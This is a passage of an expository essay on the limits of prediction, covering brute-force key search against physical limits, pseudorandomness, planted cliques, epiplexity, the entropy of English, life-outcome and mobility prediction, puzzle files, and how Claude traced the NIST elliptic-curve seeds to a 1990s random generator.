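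The civilisation has to pay for each trial. A computer that reuses its memory erases old results, and the second law of thermodynamics requires it to give off at least k_B T ln 2 of heat for each random bit it erases, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature at which it sheds the heat. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, puts this minimum at 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules in deep space, where the temperature is about 2.7 kelvin. With one erasure per key, trying them all takes

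2^256 × 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁴ J.

The Sun will give off about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules over ten billion years, so the search would use the lifetime output of about 25 billion Suns.

Gurses also estimates how many operations per second a civilisation could perform with a given amount of power. The last two columns below apply those rates to the key search, assuming one operation per key.

| Power available | Operations per second | All 128-bit keys | All 256-bit keys |
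|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's energy supply in 2025, with present logic gates | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 800 years | 3 × 10⁴¹ years |
| About one star, with ideal computers | 3.8 × 10⁴⁸ | Under a billionth of a second | 10²¹ years |
| Ten billion times as much, the scale of a galaxy | 3.8 × 10⁵⁸ | Under a billionth of a second | 10¹¹ years |

A real trial takes thousands of operations, so the true times would be longer. Even so, physics does not strictly rule out the search for a 256-bit key. Arbital's estimate of 10^100 computations for our universe is also well above the roughly 10^77 possible keys. A 512-bit key has about 10^154 possible values, more than a civilisation could try under any of the physical limits discussed below.

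### Ways around the search

The figure of 25 billion Suns is for a computer that erases information as it runs. In 1973 the American physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can avoid erasing by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. Gurses notes that such reversible computing has no minimum energy per step, but that it needs extra space and must run more slowly to waste less energy.

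A quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm, which searches N possibilities in about √N steps. For a 256-bit key, this is 2^128 steps, or about 3 × 10³⁸. At a billion steps per second, one machine would need about 10²² years. Because the steps have to follow one another, a trillion machines working together would be only a million times faster. Doubling the key length brings the number of steps back up to 2^256.

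Both methods still search for the key. A mathematical shortcut could make the search unnecessary, and nobody has proved that good ciphers have no such shortcut. This is related to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Checking a key is quick, so if the answer is yes, there is also a quick way to find keys. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described the problem as unsolved in late November 2026. A proof that the answer is no would not establish that any cipher is safe, because finding the key could be hard in the worst case but easy for most keys.

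Recent events cast some doubt on this assumption. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency urged a move to stronger encryption after AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. Government agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

### Pseudorandom streams

The cipher's output is pseudorandom, which means that a short rule produces it but no feasible computation can distinguish it from random bits. Cryptographers define this precisely using a function that stretches k random bits into a longer string of n bits. The function is a pseudorandom generator if every polynomial-time test passes its output and n fair coin tosses at almost the same rate. A polynomial-time test is one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of k. "Almost" means that the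 difference between the two rates shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on.

This definition also covers programs that weren't designed to test the generator. Finzi and colleagues give the example of quicksort, a sorting method that uses random numbers. If it ran noticeably slower with pseudorandom numbers, timing it would distinguish them from truly random ones. The definition is equivalent to saying that no polynomial-time method can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing.

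Pseudorandom generators exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes seems to be one such function. Researchers have many candidates but haven't proved that any of them is one-way.

### A clique among a million people

A similar gap arises in statistics, without any cipher. Suppose a table records whether each pair among a million people has met. Someone filled in each entry by flipping a fair coin, then picked a group at random and recorded all its members as having met one another. The analyst has to find this group, known as a hidden or planted clique.

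Cliques also arise by chance. Among n people, the largest chance clique has about 2 log₂ n members, which gives 40 for a million people. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) explains that no procedure can identify a hidden clique clearly below this size, while exhaustive search can identify one clearly above it. The formula is accurate only for very large n. For a million people, a direct calculation puts the largest chance clique at about 33 members and the expected number of chance cliques of 40 at about 10⁻⁴³. Anyone who finds a hidden clique of 40 can therefore be almost certain that it did not arise by chance.

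Fast methods work only when the clique is much larger. The simplest is to count how many people each person has met. People outside the clique have met about 500,000, give or take 500. Belonging to a hidden clique of 1,000 adds about 500, no more than the ordinary variation, so counting works only for cliques of several thousand. Standard methods that analyse the whole table at once can detect a clique of about √n, or 1,000.

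Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, show how much longer it takes to find smaller cliques. This table applies some of their results to a group of a million people. The figures ignore constant factors and hold strictly only as n, the number of people, grows without limit.

| Members of the hidden clique | Growth of running time | Steps for a million people |
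|---|---|---|
| 607 | n^2.00 | 10¹² |
| 332 | n^2.37 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 152 | n^3.25 | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 76 | n^4.20 | 2 × 10²⁵ |

No known polynomial-time method works for cliques that become vanishingly small compared with √n. Most researchers believe that none exists, partly because several broad families of algorithms provably fail. This too is a conjecture, and work that extends it to other hidden patterns, such as *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026), still relies on a similar unproven assumption.

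The civilisation could search a table of this size without a polynomial-time method, by building groups one person at a time and dropping each group as soon as two members turned out not to have met. It could not check all 10^192 groups of 40 people, but the table contains only about 10^47 groups of any size whose members have all met. With the power of one star, the civilisation could perform 100,000 operations on each of these and finish within an hour. With humanity's present energy and logic gates, the same work would take about 3 × 10^16 years. A table of ten billion people would contain about 10^137 such groups, and even the civilisation would need a better method.

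### Time-bounded complexity and logical depth

The usual measures of information describe the cipher's output as it appears to the unlimited analyst, while an analyst with limited time sees noise. A million bits of output have a Shannon entropy of just 256 bits, because only the key is random. Their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints them, is at most about 5,256 bits.

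Time-bounded complexity is one attempt to account for the analyst's limits. It counts only programs that finish within a given number of steps. This restriction makes no difference to the cipher, because a program that contains the key runs quickly. The analyst still has to find that program, and time-bounded complexity does not measure the difficulty of doing so.

In 1988 Bennett proposed another measure, logical depth, which is the time a string's shortest program takes to print it. To keep the measure stable, he also allowed programs a few bits longer than the shortest and took the fastest of them. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A record of coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the tosses and copies them out. The state of a simulated world after a trillion steps may be deep, if no shorter calculation leads to it.

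The cipher's output is shallow because its program is fast. A civilisation can fail to predict a deep stream even with the right program, because it lacks the time to run it. The six-state machine mentioned earlier is an extreme case, since its rules fit on a postcard but no civilisation could run it until it stops.

### Structure and apparent randomness

Finzi and colleagues introduced a measure in January 2026 that does register the difficulty of the cipher. They call it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. For a time limit T, they consider every program P that can calculate probabilities for the data X within that time. They choose the one that minimises

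|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its expected surprise at the data. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity, or the structure that an analyst with this time limit can use. The remaining surprise is the time-bounded entropy, or apparent randomness.

Finzi and colleagues prove that an analyst limited to polynomial time finds almost n bits of apparent randomness and almost no structure in n bits from a pseudorandom generator. The theorem concerns generators whose keys can grow without limit, so it applies only roughly to a stream of a million bits.

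| Measure, in bits | Cipher with a 256-bit key | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 256 | 1,000,000 |
| Kolmogorov complexity | About 5,256 | About 1,000,000 |
| Time-bounded complexity | About 5,256 | About 1,000,000 |
| Apparent randomness with limited time | About 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Epiplexity with limited time | Almost none | Almost none |

Finzi and colleagues say that computation can create information in this sense, since it can turn a short key into a long string that appears random. This does not contradict the data-processing inequality, which limits what an analyst who can make full use of data can learn about their source. Such an analyst can still learn at most 256 bits about the key's coin tosses from the million bits.

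Nobody can search every program, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. As a network learns, its prediction error on new examples falls. They add up how far the error at each step exceeds its final level, and treat the total as the amount of structure the network has learned. A more rigorous method, which encodes the training of one network by another, usually gives an estimate several times smaller but tends to rank data sets in the same order. Both estimates depend on how well neural networks learn, so they may miss structure that a better method would find.

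### Experiments with limited analysts

In one experiment, networks saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps of a cellular automaton. Under rule 15, they soon learned to predict it perfectly, and the estimates of structure and randomness were both low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the result was almost entirely apparent randomness. Under rule 54, they improved slowly and learned a lot of structure. All three rules are equally short, and the unlimited analyst could calculate every outcome exactly.

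In another experiment, the network had to predict the row four steps later under rule 30 with some of the starting cells hidden. Each hidden cell doubled the number of possible starting rows, and the computation needed for good predictions grew exponentially. The researchers think the network may have learned to test every possible starting row against the cells already revealed.

The order of data also matters to a limited analyst, although for an unlimited one the total information is the same in either order. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Working out the position from the moves is easy, but working out the moves from the position requires guessing how the game went. The position-first order left more apparent randomness, but the networks also learned more structure from it. They were later about as good at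 chess puzzles as networks trained on the other order, and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

In a second test of rule 54, a network with little computing power could not simulate every step, so it had to learn about the larger patterns that form and collide in the automaton. With more computing power, its estimated structure at first increased. Past a certain point, a network that calculated the intermediate steps did better, and the estimate suddenly dropped because the simple rule was now enough. A civilisation's best theory of a stream may therefore be longer than the unlimited analyst's, because it includes many concepts that replace a calculation the civilisation cannot carry out.

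The researchers expect more computing power to reveal more structure in ordinary data. In a comparison of text, chess games and small images, text had the most structure and images the least. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was apparent randomness, such as the exact values of pixels.

### How much computation physics allows

The energy of a physical system limits how many times per second it can change from one distinguishable state to another. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this limit to the observable universe. He found that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations, including reversible ones, on 10^90 bits since it began, or on 10^120 bits if gravity can also store information.

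Krauss and Starkman argue in *Universal Limits on Computation* that a civilisation could process only a finite amount of information, even in infinite time, because accelerating cosmic expansion puts most of the universe's energy permanently out of reach. It follows, according to *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009), that no civilisation could keep doubling its computing power at the pace of Moore's law for more than about 600 years. At 18 months per doubling, that is 400 doublings, or a factor of about 10^120.

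Gurses calculates a similar total, about 5 × 10^122 irreversible operations within the region that a single civilisation can ever use. At one operation per key, that is enough to try every key of up to 407 bits. The limit does not apply to reversible computing, but Krauss and Starkman argued in an earlier paper, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, that even computers that waste almost no energy could not perform infinitely many computations with a finite supply of energy.

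Totals of this kind overstate what the civilisation could do on tasks that have to proceed step by step. Gurses calculates that it would need a radiator so large that light would take 50,000 years to cross it to give off a galaxy's worth of heat at 3 kelvin, so most of its operations could not depend on one another. This hardly matters for a key search, because computers can divide the work, but it makes deep streams much harder to predict.

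The limits also depend on current physics, which has been revised before. The physicist Freeman Dyson calculated that life in an ever-expanding universe could process unlimited information with finite energy. The discovery that the expansion is accelerating undermined that conclusion.

*The problem of what exists* treats 10^120 as a limit on what deterministic laws can predict even in principle, because nothing in the universe could carry out a larger calculation. This is a reasonable use of "in principle", but it makes predictability depend on the date. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* points out that the limit rises as the universe ages. A stream could therefore become predictable in principle without changing. Defining the phrase by what an unlimited analyst could predict avoids this dependence on the date.

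### Wolpert's theorem

A predictor inside the universe it predicts faces a further limit that more computing power cannot remove. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) gives a general proof. It describes any device that predicts, observes or remembers by how someone sets it up and the yes-or-no answer it then gives. The device can infer a fact if, for every yes-or-no question about that fact, some setup guarantees the right answer.

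For every such device, there is a question it cannot reliably answer. Suppose a computer in a deterministic universe will display "yes" or "no" at noon. Let G be the set of all possible states of the universe at noon in which the display reads "yes". The laws of physics turn these into a set of states at one o'clock, H. Now ask the computer whether the universe will be outside H at one o'clock:

1. If it displays "yes", the universe is in G at noon and so in H at one o'clock. The right answer was "no".
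2. If it displays "no", the universe is not in G at noon. As long as different states never evolve into the same one, it will be outside H at one o'clock. The right answer was "yes".

The argument does not depend on the computer's speed, or on chaos or quantum chance. It holds even if someone has loaded the correct answer into the computer's memory, because displaying that answer makes it wrong. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), a later version of the work, notes that the argument also covers universes with only finitely many possible states.

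Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot each infer the other's answers if every setting of one is compatible with every setting of the other. If they could, someone could set the first device to always give the same answer as the second, and the second to always give the opposite answer to the first. These settings are compatible, so the two answers would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

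Wolpert shows that for any particular fact, some possible device can infer it, so his theorem does not identify anything that is unknowable to everyone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* that it had always seemed obvious to him that being part of the universe constrains a predictor. He doubted that Laplace would have disagreed, but thought it useful to spell out the assumptions.

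The theorem has little effect on a civilisation that studies a finished record, because its forecasts can't change the record. It matters if the forecasts reach the people who produce the stream. If the civilisation told Ashley which of two boxes she would open, she could open the other. Giving each box a probability of one half would avoid a confident mistake, but the forecast would then incur one bit of surprise each time. The unlimited analyst avoids this problem only because the thought experiment places it outside the world and lets it read the stream without affecting it.

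### Claims about a civilisation

The civilisation could find the hidden clique of 40, because there is a method with few enough steps for it to carry out. The unlimited analyst needs only data that fit a single answer, as 276 bits of output normally fit only one 256-bit key. The guarantee that the unlimited analyst's total error is limited does not apply to the civilisation, whose error might grow by one bit with every bit of the cipher's output for as long as the stream lasts.

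When the stream contains the information, the claim that the civilisation couldn't use it usually rests on the unproved assumption that no shortcut exists. For example, every known method of breaking a cipher with a 512-bit key would take too long, but nobody can yet prove that the civilisation would fail to break it.

Picturing a civilisation, as Blaine advises, therefore gives a different answer from Solomonoff induction for some facts in Ashley's record. Suppose she once scrolled through a long encrypted file without knowing its 512-bit key. If only one key turns the file into readable English, the unlimited analyst could read it, so the text is in her record. A civilisation might never decrypt the file, even if it studied the same record until the last star went out.

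## Estimates of the limit for real data

We know that the unlimited analyst could read Ashley's encrypted file because people designed the cipher and know how it works. Nobody designed English prose or the course of a child's schooling, so we have no known rule from which to calculate how predictable they are. Researchers have to build predictors and measure how well they do, and a predictor's score sets only a minimum on how predictable the data are.

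Suppose that the next observation has true probabilities p and a forecaster uses probabilities q. The forecaster's average surprise is

−Σ p log₂ q = H + Σ p log₂ (p/q),

where H is the entropy. The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, its entropy is 0.47 bits, and a forecaster who gives heads 70 per cent has an average surprise of 0.64 bits. Someone who knows only this score can conclude that the entropy is at most 0.64. It could be 0.47, or even zero if the tosses follow a hidden rule. The score therefore shows that at least so much is predictable, and it leaves open how much more there is to find. Even this requires a long enough test on data that the forecaster has not already seen.

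### The entropy of English

In 1951 Shannon measured the predictability of English with a guessing game. A player reads the text so far and keeps guessing the next letter until right, and someone records the number of guesses. An identical twin of the player, making the same guesses, could reconstruct the whole text from these numbers, so the text's entropy per letter is no greater than that of the numbers. If a player needs one guess for 80 per cent of letters, two for 10 per cent, and three, four, five, six or seven for 2 per cent each, the numbers have an entropy of 1.15 bits, compared with 4.75 bits for a random choice among 26 letters and a space.

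Shannon put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter given 100 letters of context, and he thought it was levelling off. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, recall that Hilberg later interpreted the same results as showing that uncertainty falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the context length, so four times as much context would halve it, and it might never level off.

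Scheibner and colleagues played Shannon's game with four language models, neural networks that give a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). They scored each model on 30,000 passages from the web by how improbable it had rated each token that came next. With 100 characters of context, the scores were within Shannon's bounds. The scores kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, the longest tested. Roughly half of the decline in one model's uncertainty came from a growing share of tokens that it could predict almost with certainty.

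They also looked for long-range patterns without a model, by counting how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance. In web text, characters thousands of places apart still had a little mutual information. It shrank by only about a quarter each time the distance grew tenfold.

Poetry was less predictable than other text, and its scores did seem to reach a plateau. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether this is a property of poetry or whether the models had less poetry to learn from.

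All these scores are upper bounds on the entropy. Three of the four models gave almost identical scores beyond 1,000 characters, but this is weak evidence that they had reached the limit, because all of them have the same basic design and were trained on large collections of text. The researchers trained the fourth model themselves and tracked its progress. Its score for short contexts came close to its final value early in training, while its score for long contexts improved much more slowly. More training or a better model might therefore reveal more long-range structure.

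A model's own uncertainty can't replace its score, because a model that always gave one outcome a probability of 1 would have an entropy of zero, however often it was wrong. Qwen3, one of the four models, was overconfident, with an average uncertainty lower than its average surprisal on the actual data.

De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, offers an explanation for the slow decline. If each text follows a grammar of its own, a reader becomes less uncertain about that grammar as they see more of the text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) splits texts into nested units of meaning, from the main idea down to single words, and calculates an entropy from the statistics of the resulting trees. For several collections of text, the result is close to the entropy measured with language models. The two estimates are only partly independent,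 because a language model also does the splitting.

The stream in these tests is effectively longer than the passage, because a model that predicts the end of a 10,000-character passage also uses what it learned in training. One of the four models was trained on up to nine trillion tokens. An analyst who had only the passage and knew no English would at first predict much less accurately. The measured figures therefore estimate how predictable a passage is to someone who has already read a large part of the web.

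### Unlimited computation on a fixed text

Another approach is to fix the training text and ask how well a network could predict with unlimited computation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 200 million tokens of web text and tested them on other text from the same source. With the usual methods, more computation eventually made the predictions worse, because networks with too many parameters (adjustable numbers) or too many passes through the training text fitted its accidental details.

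The researchers then applied a much stronger penalty to large parameter values, up to 30 times the usual strength. Now bigger networks always did better, and the scores followed a smooth curve:

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The loss is the average surprise per token, calculated with natural logarithms, so dividing it by 0.69 converts it to bits. As N grows without limit, the first term vanishes and the loss approaches 3.43. Kim and colleagues also tried averaging the predictions of many networks that had learned from the same text in a different order and from different starting points. They extrapolated those results in the same way.

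| Method | Estimated best loss | In bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Usual training, with the best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 5.41 |
| Stronger penalty, infinitely large network | 3.43 | 4.95 |
| Average of infinitely many networks with 300 million parameters | 3.34 | 4.82 |
| The same, with more passes and a weaker penalty for each network | 3.27 | 4.72 |
| Average of infinitely many infinitely large networks | 3.17 | 4.57 |

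A different method, using the same 200 million tokens, lowered the estimated limit of 3.43 by 0.26. Even averaging three ordinary networks gave a lower loss than the 3.43 estimated for an infinitely large network. The original estimate had looked well measured, because repeating the experiment with different random choices moved it by at most 0.02 and the extrapolation was small. The formula gives 3.47 for the largest network trained, which had 1.4 billion parameters, so extrapolating to infinite size changes the loss by only about 0.04.

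In another experiment, a network with 300 million parameters learned from 200 million tokens of text and then generated new text. A second network of the same size, which learned from a mixture of the original and generated text, predicted better than the first. By the data-processing inequality, the generated text can contain no information about the source that was missing from the original tokens, so the first network had not extracted everything from them.

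Later work has found that the estimate depends on further training choices. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best achievable loss depends substantially on batch size, the amount of text a network processes between adjustments, which earlier work had explored less. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports that, with a fixed text, the loss stops improving after a finite amount of computation, at a minimum that depends on the training method. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) defines the limit for a fixed text as the level that additional training "in any form" could approach. Even this definition is narrower than the one for an unlimited analyst, who could compare all computable hypotheses without training a network.

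Kim and colleagues also extrapolated to infinite text. They repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the extrapolations for three of their methods gave a final loss between 1.89 and 1.96. If the methods become perfect with infinite text and computation, their losses should all equal the entropy of the text, so this near agreement is encouraging. At four to five characters per token, a loss in this range would be about 0.55 to 0.7 bits per character.

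But that figure is a long extrapolation from the data. According to the fitted curves, halving the distance to the final loss takes about 19 times as much text. To come within 0.1 of it, the best method would need at least 30,000 times the original 200 million tokens. Any pattern that all these networks learn poorly would also raise all three estimates.

### School grades at fifteen

More text is easy to collect, but each person has only one life to study. The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, used a study that has followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The organisers asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes when the children were 15, using 12,942 items of information about each family collected between the child's birth and age nine. These included income, the parents' relationship and teachers' reports. For school grades,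 the teams could learn from the known grades of 2,121 children, and the organisers then tested the predictions on other children.

The best prediction of grades scored 0.19 on a scale where always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. Scores for the other outcomes were also low. A simple formula with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

Low scores are hard to interpret when an outcome is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* discusses this problem for the challenge's yes-or-no outcomes, such as eviction. In the training data, 6 per cent of families were evicted. Suppose that a tenth of families have a 30 per cent risk of eviction and the rest have a 3.3 per cent risk. A forecaster who knew every family's risk would score only 0.11, even though some families have nine times the risk of others. That would be the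 best possible score if nothing else about eviction could be known in advance.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, investigated why the predictions of grades failed. They began by dividing the error into two parts. If Y is a child's grade, X is everything in the record and f(X) is the prediction, then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

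Suppose three children have identical records and their average grades are 2, 3 and 4. The best single prediction for all of them is 3, and its average squared error is 0.67. Lundberg and colleagues call this 0.67 the irreducible error, because no method can reduce it without a better record. A forecaster who predicts 2.5 adds a learning error of 0.5², or 0.25, for a total error of 0.92.

The researchers then interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families, choosing many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best algorithm had predicted. They found several things that could not be seen in the record or were recorded badly.

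| Child | Predicted grade | Actual grade | What the record lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He took online classes in the basement that term and often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school, and relatives provided a home and an address near a better school |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her conflict with her mother was far worse than "not very close", the lowest answer available |

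Another child, Bella, had a happy and stable childhood until her father died unexpectedly. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. All three events happened after the last item in her record.

The main interviewer for each family did not know the child's predicted or actual grade, which made the interviewer less likely to look for an explanation that fit. But the families knew the outcome, and people can usually find a reason for what has already happened. The interviews therefore provide plausible causes of the prediction errors, but don't measure how much of the error each cause explains. They also did not identify a few extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

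A longer record would reduce the irreducible error but make learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 items had only two possible answers, there would be about 10^3,896 possible records, so two children are unlikely to have the same record. A forecaster with 2,121 examples therefore has to guess which differences between children matter.

Learning error is therefore partly a limit of the data. An analyst with unlimited computing power would still have only 2,121 examples, so could not work out the exact average grade for every possible record. Better analysis can remove only the part of the learning error that comes from using those examples badly. The score of 0.19 doesn't show how large that part is.

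### A ceiling for human movement

In 2010 the physicists Chaoming Song, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues tried to calculate a limit directly. They studied three months of records from 50,000 mobile phone users, using the nearest phone mast as each user's location. They concluded that the best possible method could predict a typical user's location in the next hour at most 93 per cent of the time.

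Their calculation started from an estimate of the entropy S of each user's next location, based on how often stretches of the user's past movements repeated. They then used Fano's inequality, which relates entropy to the share Π of predictions that can be correct:

S ≤ H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

H(Π) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability Π, and N is the number of places the person visits. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the prediction is right, and the second is the uncertainty about where the person is when the prediction is wrong. For someone with 75 places and an entropy of 0.8 bits, the two sides are equal when Π is 0.93, and any higher Π would violate the inequality.

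The inequality is a theorem, but the estimate of S can be wrong. If counting repeated stretches misses some patterns, the estimated entropy is too high and the ceiling too low. In 2019 Vaibhav Kulkarni and colleagues reported that neural networks had exceeded ceilings calculated in this way. No predictor can beat a true ceiling on average, so those ceilings must have been too low. Kulkarni and colleagues attributed the error to patterns that extend over long stretches of a person's movements, which the method handles badly.

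The 93 per cent also partly reflects how often people stay in the same place from one hour to the next. If someone changes place once every ten hours, a forecaster who always says "the same place as last hour" will be right 90 per cent of the time. In 2017 Edin Lind Ikanovic and Anders Mollgaard used location data from 604 people in Copenhagen to study how well one could predict the next place a person would go, and estimated a ceiling of only 71 per cent.

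### Two files with known answers

The limit is known for a puzzle, because whoever makes the data knows what there is to find. In the summer of 2022, members of an online forum tested whether real people could do anything like what the analysts do in Yudkowsky's story. One member posted a file, presented as a message from aliens that a friend at NASA had passed on, and gave everyone two weeks to work together to find the process that had generated it.

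The file contained 2,095 numbers of 64 bits each. The list starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and a short program extends it by working through it from the beginning. If the next two unused numbers are both between −2 and 2, the program appends their product plus 1, the first minus the second, and the second minus the first. Otherwise it appends half of the next number. Because 2.1 is too large, the program first appends 0.65 and 1.05, the halves of 1.3 and 2.1. It then uses −0.5 and 0.65 to append 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

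The participants needed two days. One of them recognised that each block of 64 bits was a number in the standard format computers use for decimals. Others noticed that many numbers appeared next to their negatives, and the eventual solver saw that some were half of an earlier number. The solver's program, about 15 lines long, reproduced the file exactly.

An ordinary compression program had reduced the file only to 59 per cent of its original size, or about 80,000 bits. The solver's program takes up a few thousand bits. The compressed size therefore overestimated the information in the file by a factor of more than 20.

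Some participants thought the contest was too easy. One had earlier argued that people could not decode an arbitrary file, but had explicitly excluded files in common formats. The puzzle's creator regretted using a standard format and added that the file contained every step of the process, whereas scientists usually see only a few measurements of a much larger system. The contest shows that a crowd can quickly find an unfamiliar rule when it can read the numbers, but it is poor evidence about a message in an unknown format.

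A harder sequel, *Challenge*, soon followed. Its author said the generating program was about as short as the first solution and used only basic operations, but took nearly ten minutes to run. In the first file, each number depended on only one or two earlier numbers, so people could find the rule by comparing numbers. The author removed this shortcut in *Challenge* and said they would be "shocked if anyone solved this one". By May 2024 nobody had posted a solution on its page.

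If the author's description is accurate, a short program produces the file, so it remains unsolved despite having structure. This may be only because few people studied it, rather than because it exceeds human skill. A commenter suspected that many people had used up their effort and interest on the first puzzle.

### The seeds of the standard curves

Sometimes people study real data for decades and miss a simple rule. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations now used to protect a large share of web traffic. One coefficient of each curve is computed from a published 160-bit number, called a seed, by a fixed procedure that scrambles it. The designers therefore could not choose the coefficient directly, but they could have tried seeds until one gave a curve with a secret weakness. The seeds came from the US National Security Agency, which did not explain how it had chosen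 them.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best-known story, that Jerry Solinas, an employee of the agency, had produced them by scrambling a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He no longer remembered the exact words. In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the answer, and people tried many sentences without success.

In October 2026 an employee of Anthropic, an AI company, put the question to an internal version of its language model Claude. According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, the employee did not mention the story about the sentence, and Claude found the answer in less than half an hour. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, describes the steps:

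1. Claude guessed that the seeds came from a random number generator in a common programming library of the 1990s, and wrote a program to test the idea.
2. In some seeds, every block of 32 bits began with a 0. The probability of this happening by chance was 1 in 5,810, and one such generator returns only 31 bits at a time.
3. The generator multiplies its current state by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder. Claude used a standard mathematical method to recover the hidden states behind the seeds.
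4. The same arithmetic works backwards. Claude traced the states back to their starting values, which were clock times in seconds between May 1997 and April 1998.

*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) lists the starting times of six runs that reproduce ten published seeds. Valsorda wrote his own program to check the result. The seed of P-256, the most widely discussed curve, is number 1,842 in a run that began at 01:52:34 universal time on 16 August 1997.

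Such matches cannot be coincidences. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and the longest successful run went through 7,026 candidates, so a search of that size would cover about 4 × 10¹¹ possible seeds. The probability that any of them would match a given 160-bit number by chance is about 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

A modern computer could generate all those candidates within a day, so computing power was not the obstacle. The method that recovered the hidden states dates from 1982. People had failed because they were testing the wrong kind of hypothesis, and testing more sentences would never have helped.

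Claude relied on knowledge of old software that the seeds do not contain, but an unlimited analyst with only the ten seeds might still have found the rule. The six starting times take about 30 bits each to specify, and the positions of the ten seeds in their runs take about 13 bits each, for a total of roughly 310 bits. The seeds total 1,600 bits. A program that regenerates them would therefore be shorter than the seeds if it could describe the generator in fewer than about 1,300 bits, and whether it could depends on the universal machine.

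The discovery also limits what the agency could have done. Valsorda calculates that someone who could choose any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 usable seeds after it, would have had about 30 bits of freedom, while the known proposal for planting a weakness needed 70. The six runs also produced 11 usable seeds that nobody published. Valsorda tested several explanations for this, but none fitted. The choice of which seeds to publish may have followed a rule that nobody has guessed, or depended on something that left no trace in the numbers.

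### Telling the two limits apart

An obvious test is to give the same data to different analysts. If they do better, the old score reflected a limit of the first analysts, as it did for Kim's networks and the people searching for a joke. If they do no better, they may share the first analysts' blind spot, so the best people to choose are those who work differently or have not heard the favourite explanation.

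If the same analysts make better forecasts when given more data, this does not prove that the original data lacked the information they needed. The new data may have supplied missing information, or it may have saved them a calculation they could not do. For example, the answer to one more question about a family could improve every team's forecasts even if the old record already implied that answer. Similarly, an analyst who cannot break a cipher can predict its output perfectly after receiving the key, even though a long enough stretch of output already determines the key.

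Researchers can also test analysts by hiding a pattern in real data. If the analysts miss it, their failure to find other patterns of the same kind is weak evidence that none exist. Success is evidence only that they can find similar patterns, so analysts who can spot halved numbers might still fail to recognize the output of a pseudorandom generator seeded from a clock.

Repeated cases can be used to estimate the limit without any predictor if the cases are independent and the record contains everything the forecaster may use. For example, across pairs of children with identical records, half the average squared difference between their grades estimates the irreducible error. This method fails for a stream because its whole past never occurs twice, so there are no exact repeats to compare. Shorter sequences do repeat, but comparing them can make a predictable stream look random. In a million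 bits from a good cipher, each sequence of ten bits occurs about a thousand times, and the next bit is a 1 about half the time. This looks like pure chance, although the key determines every bit.

The remaining argument is about how the data came to exist. Bella's record ended when she was nine. If nothing in it was related to her father's later death, the record would have been equally probable whether or not he was going to die, and no analysis of it could have predicted his death. This is a good reason to attribute that error to the data, and it doesn't depend on how many teams entered the challenge. It does depend on the record being unrelated to his death, which could turn out to be false, for example if an early answer about his health had contained a warning.
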